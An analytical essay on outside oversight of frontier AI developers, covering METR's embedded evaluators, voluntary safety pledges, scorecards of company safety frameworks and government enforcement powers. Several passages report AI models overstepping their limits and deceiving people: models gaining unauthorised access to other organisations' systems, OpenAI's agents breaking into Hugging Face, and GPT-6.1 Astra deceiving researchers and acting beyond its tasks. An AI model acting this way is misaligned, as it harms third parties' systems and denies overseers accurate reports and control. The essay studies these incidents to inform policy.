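Voluntary access can change within a month, faster than most legislatures could write and pass equivalent rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on frontier companies to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. By 15 October Anthropic had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. The company also provided work computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

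Trust also affects how much testers see. A developer that gives testers an unreleased model without safeguards takes a risk, and it may share more if they can't fine it. A company that expects a penalty for every admission may have its lawyers write the risk report. In August, Anthropic disclosed a good deal that made it look bad. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

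Companies can also learn from preparing for an outside review. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering files that METR had requested but not yet read, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

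### The case for a legal right

A company can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

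Government institutes may have fewer social ties to the companies, but the September dispute shows that they can lose access just as easily. A voluntary system can also do little about a developer that declines to take part, and the four companies that joined METR's pilot may well have been more careful than those that did not.

Medical device regulation is an example of stronger rules. Rost scores several oversight arrangements partly on whether an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does well on all three. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they can sell a device, and the agency can order label changes, recall products or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI. But Rost notes that most of these are narrow systems that the FDA's reviewers can still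 assess. A right to examine frontier models would be much less useful to an institute that lacked the staff to use it.

A British law would have only partly solved the problem in September. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a legal duty in the UK to share their models and a contrary request from their own government, which could have turned that request into an order. They might have launched later in Britain as a result. Still, the duty would have given them a reason to refuse the White House, and refusing to share a model would have been a breach of the law rather than a private decision.

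A right of access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns anything. The US centre still tests models but stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their overall judgements. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, independent scientists could form their own views, and outsiders could tell which evaluators do good work.

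On balance, the dispute strengthens the case for a legal minimum: access to a model before release, enough time to test it, and the right to publish findings and developers' refusals. The EU has already given its AI Office legal powers to demand access. Deeper arrangements, such as placing evaluators inside a company, will probably still depend on cooperation, because a law can't list everything an evaluator might want to see. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute should also do more work that doesn't need developers' permission, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI agents do.

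### What a finding obliges a developer to do

UK law does not require developers to act on the institute's findings, and the institute has no say in release decisions. So OpenAI was free to launch GPT-6.2 Astra whatever the Zero Energy test showed.

OpenAI has its own scale of risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, but OpenAI wrote the definition and decided what should happen when a model meets it.

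According to Thesis9, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. The UK test may have contributed to this, but OpenAI had said before GPT-6 Astra's launch that its own early tests could not rule out the "Critical" level, so it already had a reason to tighten its safeguards. The institute published its results about two weeks after the GPT-6.2 Astra launch, too late for outsiders to use them to argue for a delay.

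METR's reviews had a more visible effect, though mainly on documents. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's own evidence inadequate and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence. It expected Anthropic to correct the public version. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed two drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models, and it expected the public version to follow the later one. These corrections make a company's claims more accurate, but they don't change a model or delay its release.

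A published finding can also lead other people to act. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, according to Constantin. That advice could prevent damage even if OpenAI changed nothing, but it leaves the work and the cost to the organisations that might be attacked.

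## Have companies done what they pledged?

Where the law doesn't require developers to act, much depends on whether they keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive attempt to check, two years after the earliest promises. It scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments to the Biden administration.

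Seven of the companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments: to test models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish information about their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. The White House set these out in three pages and did not say what a company would have to do to fulfil them.

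### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 judgements. A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half the answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. That agreement is respectable, but the commitments were worded vaguely enough that careful readers could disagree.

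The commitment to protect model weights has three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats (such as an employee who might steal them), and limits access to staff who need it.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
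| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | 100% |
| Ten others | No | No | No | 0% |

Anthropic had described its security measures for model weights, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. Anthropic missed the third point because it described tools for managing access without saying that these tools restricted access to the weights. Nvidia sells related security services to customers but got no points because it had not clearly said that it used them on its own models. Palantir, a data analysis company, got full marks by default because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models.

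Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, and the difference also comes from Palantir's score. The average is 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, and 23% in their table of results, with ten at zero. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%) if Palantir gets none, and 11 of 48 (23%) if it gets all three. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 of 45, or 18%. By any of these figures, companies gave less evidence of protecting their weights than of keeping any other commitment.

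Companies scored an average of 53% across all eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

### Silence, free points and early signers

Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, since the description could help a thief. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises in which staff tried to make its systems misbehave, but it got no point for internal testing because it had not shown that the exercises covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

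In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found evidence of progress on testing and watermarking, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws and publishing information about models. The replies were brief, but companies could use them to mention work they had not publicised. Wang and colleagues' own findings were largely similar, so unpublicised work probably does not explain all the low scores.

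Some of the scoring rules raise the average. Half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they automatically got all four points for watermarking. With Palantir's three, that makes 35 automatic points. Without them, the companies earned 221 of 445 points, or 50%. Companies got these automatic points because the White House asked much the same of companies with very different businesses.

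The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when something else it did worked against that step. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, which they did through agreements that let the institute examine their models. The other 14 companies scored zero on this indicator, which is one of the most important of the 30 for oversight capacity.

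The commitment to publish information about models avoids the problem of silence, because a company that publishes nothing has broken it. Companies averaged 64% on this commitment and 41% on the others, excluding watermarking because of its free points. This fits the idea that a duty to report improves behaviour, but companies also had commercial reasons to publish some of this information. All 16 described what their models could do, which is useful advertising, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, and only five published the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. Microsoft and Nvidia published safety results but did not score the point because they left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks. If a pledge does not say exactly what companies must report, they can satisfy much of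 it with the parts that suit them.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership alone earned a company two points for sharing information, but leaving out those two indicators narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to 30.

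These two patterns are nearly the same, because six of the seven earliest signers are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. They did not score the companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. Like the simple averages for human rights treaties, their results therefore cannot separate the effect of signing from differences that already existed between companies.

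The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Some companies published their own accounts, and Anthropic keeps a page listing what it has done on each promise. But Wang and colleagues did not always agree with companies' accounts. Meta, for example, said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, whereas the researchers counted only information shared beyond what a company had made public. They suggest that companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment six months after signing a pledge, though somebody outside the company would still need to check it.

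### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that four companies had joined the original 16 and that 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025, so at most 12 met the February deadline. The number was still 12 in early December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

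| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

On a strict reading, 10 of the original 16 signatories (63%) had done what they promised, as had two of the four that joined later. Counting IBM and Samsung raises the original group's rate to 75%. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not treat either as a framework for managing severe risks across a company's models, which seems right given what the companies had promised.

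None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax) had published a framework, and neither had Mistral, the best-known French developer. These gaps matter more than the overall rate suggests, because most of the leading American developers had published frameworks, but outsiders had much less information about developers in other countries.

Some frameworks would exist without the pledge, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted theirs in 2023. But Meta published its framework and Google updated its own about a week before the Paris summit, and Meta's timing in particular suggests that the deadline had some effect. That effect seems to have worn off once the deadline passed, since the total did not rise between March and December 2025, even though eight companies had still not published a full framework. A public deadline may move a company that intends to comply and doesn't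 want to look late, but it does little about one that is willing to be late indefinitely.

Ten companies signed both the White House and Seoul pledges, so adding up the signatures on both would mostly count the same firms twice. The eight that published a framework had averaged about 68% on the White House commitments, while IBM and Inflection, which didn't publish one, had averaged 45%. Ten companies is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that some are more open about safety than others, regardless of what they sign.

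Outsiders can check little else in the pledge. If a company keeps its promise to hold back a dangerous model, for example, it leaves no public document for METR to list. Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. By November 2026 Anthropic's had gone through nine versions, five of them that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*. All nine counted as one framework, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its word in a particular month has to find the version then in force. Even then, they may not be able to tell. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that many of the promises are too vague for outsiders to know whether a company has kept them.

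### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and has four layers of controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should check again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

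The outside audit improves on the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but no audit of a company's controls. METR's reviews of Anthropic have shown that an outsider who reads internal documents can find weaknesses that a test of the model would miss. But under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government. If an auditor found that a company's controls didn't work, outsiders might never know. Anyone scoring the accord as Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments would again depend on what the companies chose to publish, even to learn whether they had hired an auditor.

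The six signatories had comparatively good records. All had published a safety framework by December 2025. Five, all except xAI, had signed the 2023 commitments and averaged 71%, compared with 53% for the whole group. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already did some of what the accord describes, or had promised it before. It also reports that OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so that decision can't be credited to the accord.

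OpenAI's record shows why an outside check is worth having even for the companies that score best. It had the highest score on the 2023 commitments and full marks for testing its models, but the scores covered only documents published up to the end of 2024, so they couldn't be expected to predict what followed. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported, based on internal company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the break-in and that the company had ignored them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). No pledge had required OpenAI to report the warnings to anyone outside.

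Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would soon name someone to oversee it, after consulting the industry. He said he was also considering a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. By 8 November, almost six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The US centre would be an obvious choice for at least part of this monitoring if it resumed publishing its findings.

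The accord comes close to being a misleading pledge. Trump described it as "a form of protection" and compared it to a constitution. Earlier the same day, he had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in place of federal legislation. Trump already opposed such legislation before the accord existed, so the signatures probably didn't change his mind, though they may have made his position easier to defend.

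The signatories left room for something stronger in the accord, which states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress codified them, the most useful addition would be a requirement to send the auditors' findings to a body outside the company.

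## What do published safety frameworks bind companies to?

All six companies that signed the accord had published a safety framework, which is usually longer and more detailed than a pledge. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and cautioned that many of the measures in them are voluntary.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored 12 frameworks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere's to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%.

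### Scoring 12 frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in older high-risk industries, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | What a framework should contain | Median | Highest company | All the best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and an account of how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
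| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and measurable warning signs | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards, and evidence that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, and who audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column gives the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that combined all of the highest-scoring passages in one framework would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more by copying commitments that others have already published. This is clearest for governance, where banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, described a formal risk committee of managers, and seven of the 12 frameworks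 had nothing on internal audit.

The 54% may be a little too high, because companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. A company can more easily promise strict controls on dangerous models if it is unlikely to build one soon.

The criterion on risk tolerance, for example, asks whether a framework describes, at least in words, the most risk the company is willing to accept for each type of risk. The researchers looked for relevant passages and scored each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI got 50% because it gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without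 defining it.

A separate criterion is whether a company specifies a probability of harm as well as a severity, and no company scored above 10%. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back. Under the same definition, a company could accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of that harm or insist on less than one in a million.

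The companies commit to little outside oversight in these documents. None of the 12 promised to let external evaluators report their findings without interference, so all scored 0% on that criterion. G42 promised yearly external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised a similar review about once a year, covering whether it had followed its procedures but not whether they worked.

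### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was serious enough, and OpenAI listed "potential safeguards". A company could do none of these things without breaking a commitment. OpenAI made a firmer promise for its highest risk level, to "halt further development", but it left final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept remaining risks.

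Several companies also tie their standards to what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own similar model adds little risk, and a third can point to the first two. All three would have followed their frameworks while the total risk grew. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, reasonably replies that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage if others go ahead anyway, a problem no company can solve by rewriting its own framework.

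Companies can also change the wording after publication. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues lowered some of the two companies' scores as a result.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | It "may" give outside teams unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" |
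| Google DeepMind | Its safety argument for a model "will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for speeding up AI research, with doubling as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee the framework | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's case is the most worrying. Its draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final version without them. xAI could fairly say that a draft wasn't binding. But it also released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite having committed to share evaluation results.

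Stelling and colleagues do not assume that a company's practice got worse whenever its wording did. A company might improve its internal process while simplifying the public document, or drop a threshold that was badly designed. Neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment. California law and the EU's code of practice now refer to these frameworks, so changes to them matter more.

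### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a long public record of revisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the first version, from September 2023, as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable.

A year later Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days past a three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The review is decent evidence that people inside the company treated the policy as a set of rules, since outsiders would have struggled to notice a three-day delay. But in October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between evaluations to six months, which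 shows how easily a company can relax a rule it has just broken.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, but in May it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic could therefore meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model.

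Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, changed the central promise. According to Stelling and colleagues, it removed commitments that required Anthropic to pause regardless of what other companies did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The argument is serious, but it also serves the interests of a company that would rather not stop.

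The two lists differ most for very capable systems. Anthropic thinks that once AI can replace the company's entire research staff, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress, every developer should have to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits itself only to working towards that level of security. At that stage, it plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, and use AI to search the logs for problems.

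The rewrite also helped outsiders by requiring Anthropic to publish regular risk reports, one of which led METR to criticise the company's monitoring. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, has been able to request external reviews of these reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that matched all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it achieved this on 6 October 2026. A specific, dated goal is easier to check than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", even if it is less binding. But Anthropic made the comparison and graded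 the result itself.

Anthropic is still changing its policy. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redactions and reviews. In October the company said it planned a further framework, on the pace of AI development, by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

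### How far to trust SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because it compares a young industry with others that took decades to develop their practices, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. The benchmark comes from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also a co-author of the study. A different benchmark could change the ranking. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

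The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Leaving G42 out would not change the median, but it could lower the 54% figure because G42 has the top score on several criteria, including external audits.

A bigger limitation is that the scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model or the auditors it chose lacked expertise. Amazon got the top score for security measures, 74%, largely because it described them in nearly three pages. A company with better security and a shorter document would have scored lower. The study also doesn't test whether companies follow their frameworks.

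The scoring process was less rigorous than the one Wang and colleagues used for the White House commitments. One SaferAI researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed the scores. As a result, the study has no rate of agreement between independent scorers to compare with the 76% in the White House study. The scores are also going out of date. The highest, Anthropic's 34%, is for version 2.2 of its framework, which is no longer in force.

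These problems make small differences between companies hard to interpret. They matter much less for the finding that the frameworks are vague, because readers can check any score they doubt against the quotations and reasoning that Stelling and colleagues published for all 780 scores.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of behaviour. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition, has 37 indicators in six areas, and only four concern safety frameworks. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The table compares the grades for frameworks with those in *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and with SaferAI's overall scores.

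| Company | SaferAI score | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

The two scorecards broadly agree on which companies have the better frameworks. Anthropic's grade rose in the same months that it removed its promise to pause even if others did not, perhaps because the panel gave more weight to the new risk reports and external reviews. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, as the main news from the same index, that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The higher grade is compatible with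 the weaker commitments, since a company can drop an important promise and still produce a more informative framework.

Letter grades can also make small changes look large. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65.

### Did transparency really fall from 58 to 40?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models, including training data, energy use, risks and customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. However, the two editions used different indicators and covered different companies.

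Wan and colleagues kept 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for roughly describing what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The 2025 edition also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and they did badly. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so these four companies account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. This calculation ignores the five companies that were in the 2024 edition but not the 2025 one, whose absence also affects the comparison.

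Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 all 14 sent in reports written for the index, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 only seven sent reports, so the researchers searched for public information about the other six. This would have lowered some scores, but this part of the fall is not just an effect of the method, because a company that stops answering questions has become less transparent.

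Among companies scored in both years, Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6 and OpenAI by 14. Harder indicators could easily explain the smaller drops. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, even though it sent in a report, and that Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Harder indicators are a less convincing explanation for those drops. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published figures on computing, energy and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies probably became less transparent, but the headline figure exaggerates how much the industry changed.

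The index also measures much that has little to do with severe risks. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, although METR does not count it as having a full safety framework. A few indicators are more relevant. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high, but only four tested their model's risks before release and published the results at launch. Outsiders need both the thresholds and the test results to check whether a company has followed its framework.

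### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies can hold themselves to strict standards even when their frameworks are vague. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

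The decision was probably expensive. Observers expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, and OpenAI was in the middle of a rapid series of launches. Giving up a valuable product because of a test result is better evidence of a working safety standard than merely publishing one.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. They knew that OpenAI hadn't launched the model, and they had its public statement and a newspaper's account of the tests. They didn't have the full results, and they couldn't check what "the bar" was, whether OpenAI had set it before testing began, or whether the company kept using the model internally.

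The version of OpenAI's published framework that Stelling and colleagues scored described how a model should behave if it might act against the company's intentions, but it gave no measurable thresholds. Someone who had read only the framework could not have predicted how much deception OpenAI would decide was too much.

OpenAI's motives are also hard to establish. It was under pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it confirmed the decision to shelve the model the day before it signed the White House accord. Even if OpenAI acted to protect its reputation, the model is off the market, but the company may decide differently once the pressure eases. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The UK institute's Zero Energy test measured how well that model could attack a network, not whether it had stopped deceiving researchers.

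Anthropic has since provided a second example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, set out voluntary steps the company had taken. One was to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its policy. An April revision made clear that the company could still pause whenever it chose, and it can presumably resume releases whenever it chooses too.

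Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic puts a new model on general release. To learn what it trains and uses internally in the meantime, they depend on what the company publishes and on the people it lets in, such as the six METR staff.

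## What powers have been used against AI developers?

A government with the right legal powers can demand information, examine a model, order changes or ask a court for a penalty, without waiting for a company to publish a document or invite testers in. A count of laws shows little about these powers, because it doesn't separate those that exist only on paper from those an authority is equipped to use or has used against a company. Years can pass between these stages, and some powers never take effect, such as those in Colorado's 2024 act.

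| Early December 2026 | Main power over frontier developers | Who could use it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | AI Office, with about 40 safety staff | Information requests |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Attorney general | Lawsuit against OpenAI under older laws |
| New York | RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | A planned state office | None possible yet |
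| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Science ministry | Fines on hold for at least a year |
| China | Security assessment before public launch | Internet regulator | Frequent, mostly about content |
| UK | None specific to frontier models | Regulators of online safety and privacy | Investigations over Grok |

The UK reverses the usual order, since its institute has the staff to examine a frontier model but no legal powers.

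### New York, South Korea, China and the UK

A tally of AI laws passed in 2025 can include New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed that December, but developers don't have to comply until 2027. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

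South Korea's AI law is in force, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is only ₩30 million, about $20,000. The country's privacy regulator had already achieved more with an older law. In February 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea after the regulator objected to its handling of personal data. The app returned about two months later.

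China would probably rank first in the world by number of enforcement actions. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessments focus on banned content, including political content. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI apps and other products, many of them unregistered services or tools for faking images of people. The Chinese government can clearly stop an AI company from operating, but these numbers don't show whether its officials would notice that a model had become good at breaking into networks.

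British regulators have also used general laws. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X after its chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people. In February the privacy regulator began its own investigation into X and xAI. Neither regulator can use these laws to make a developer hand over an unreleased model for safety testing.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

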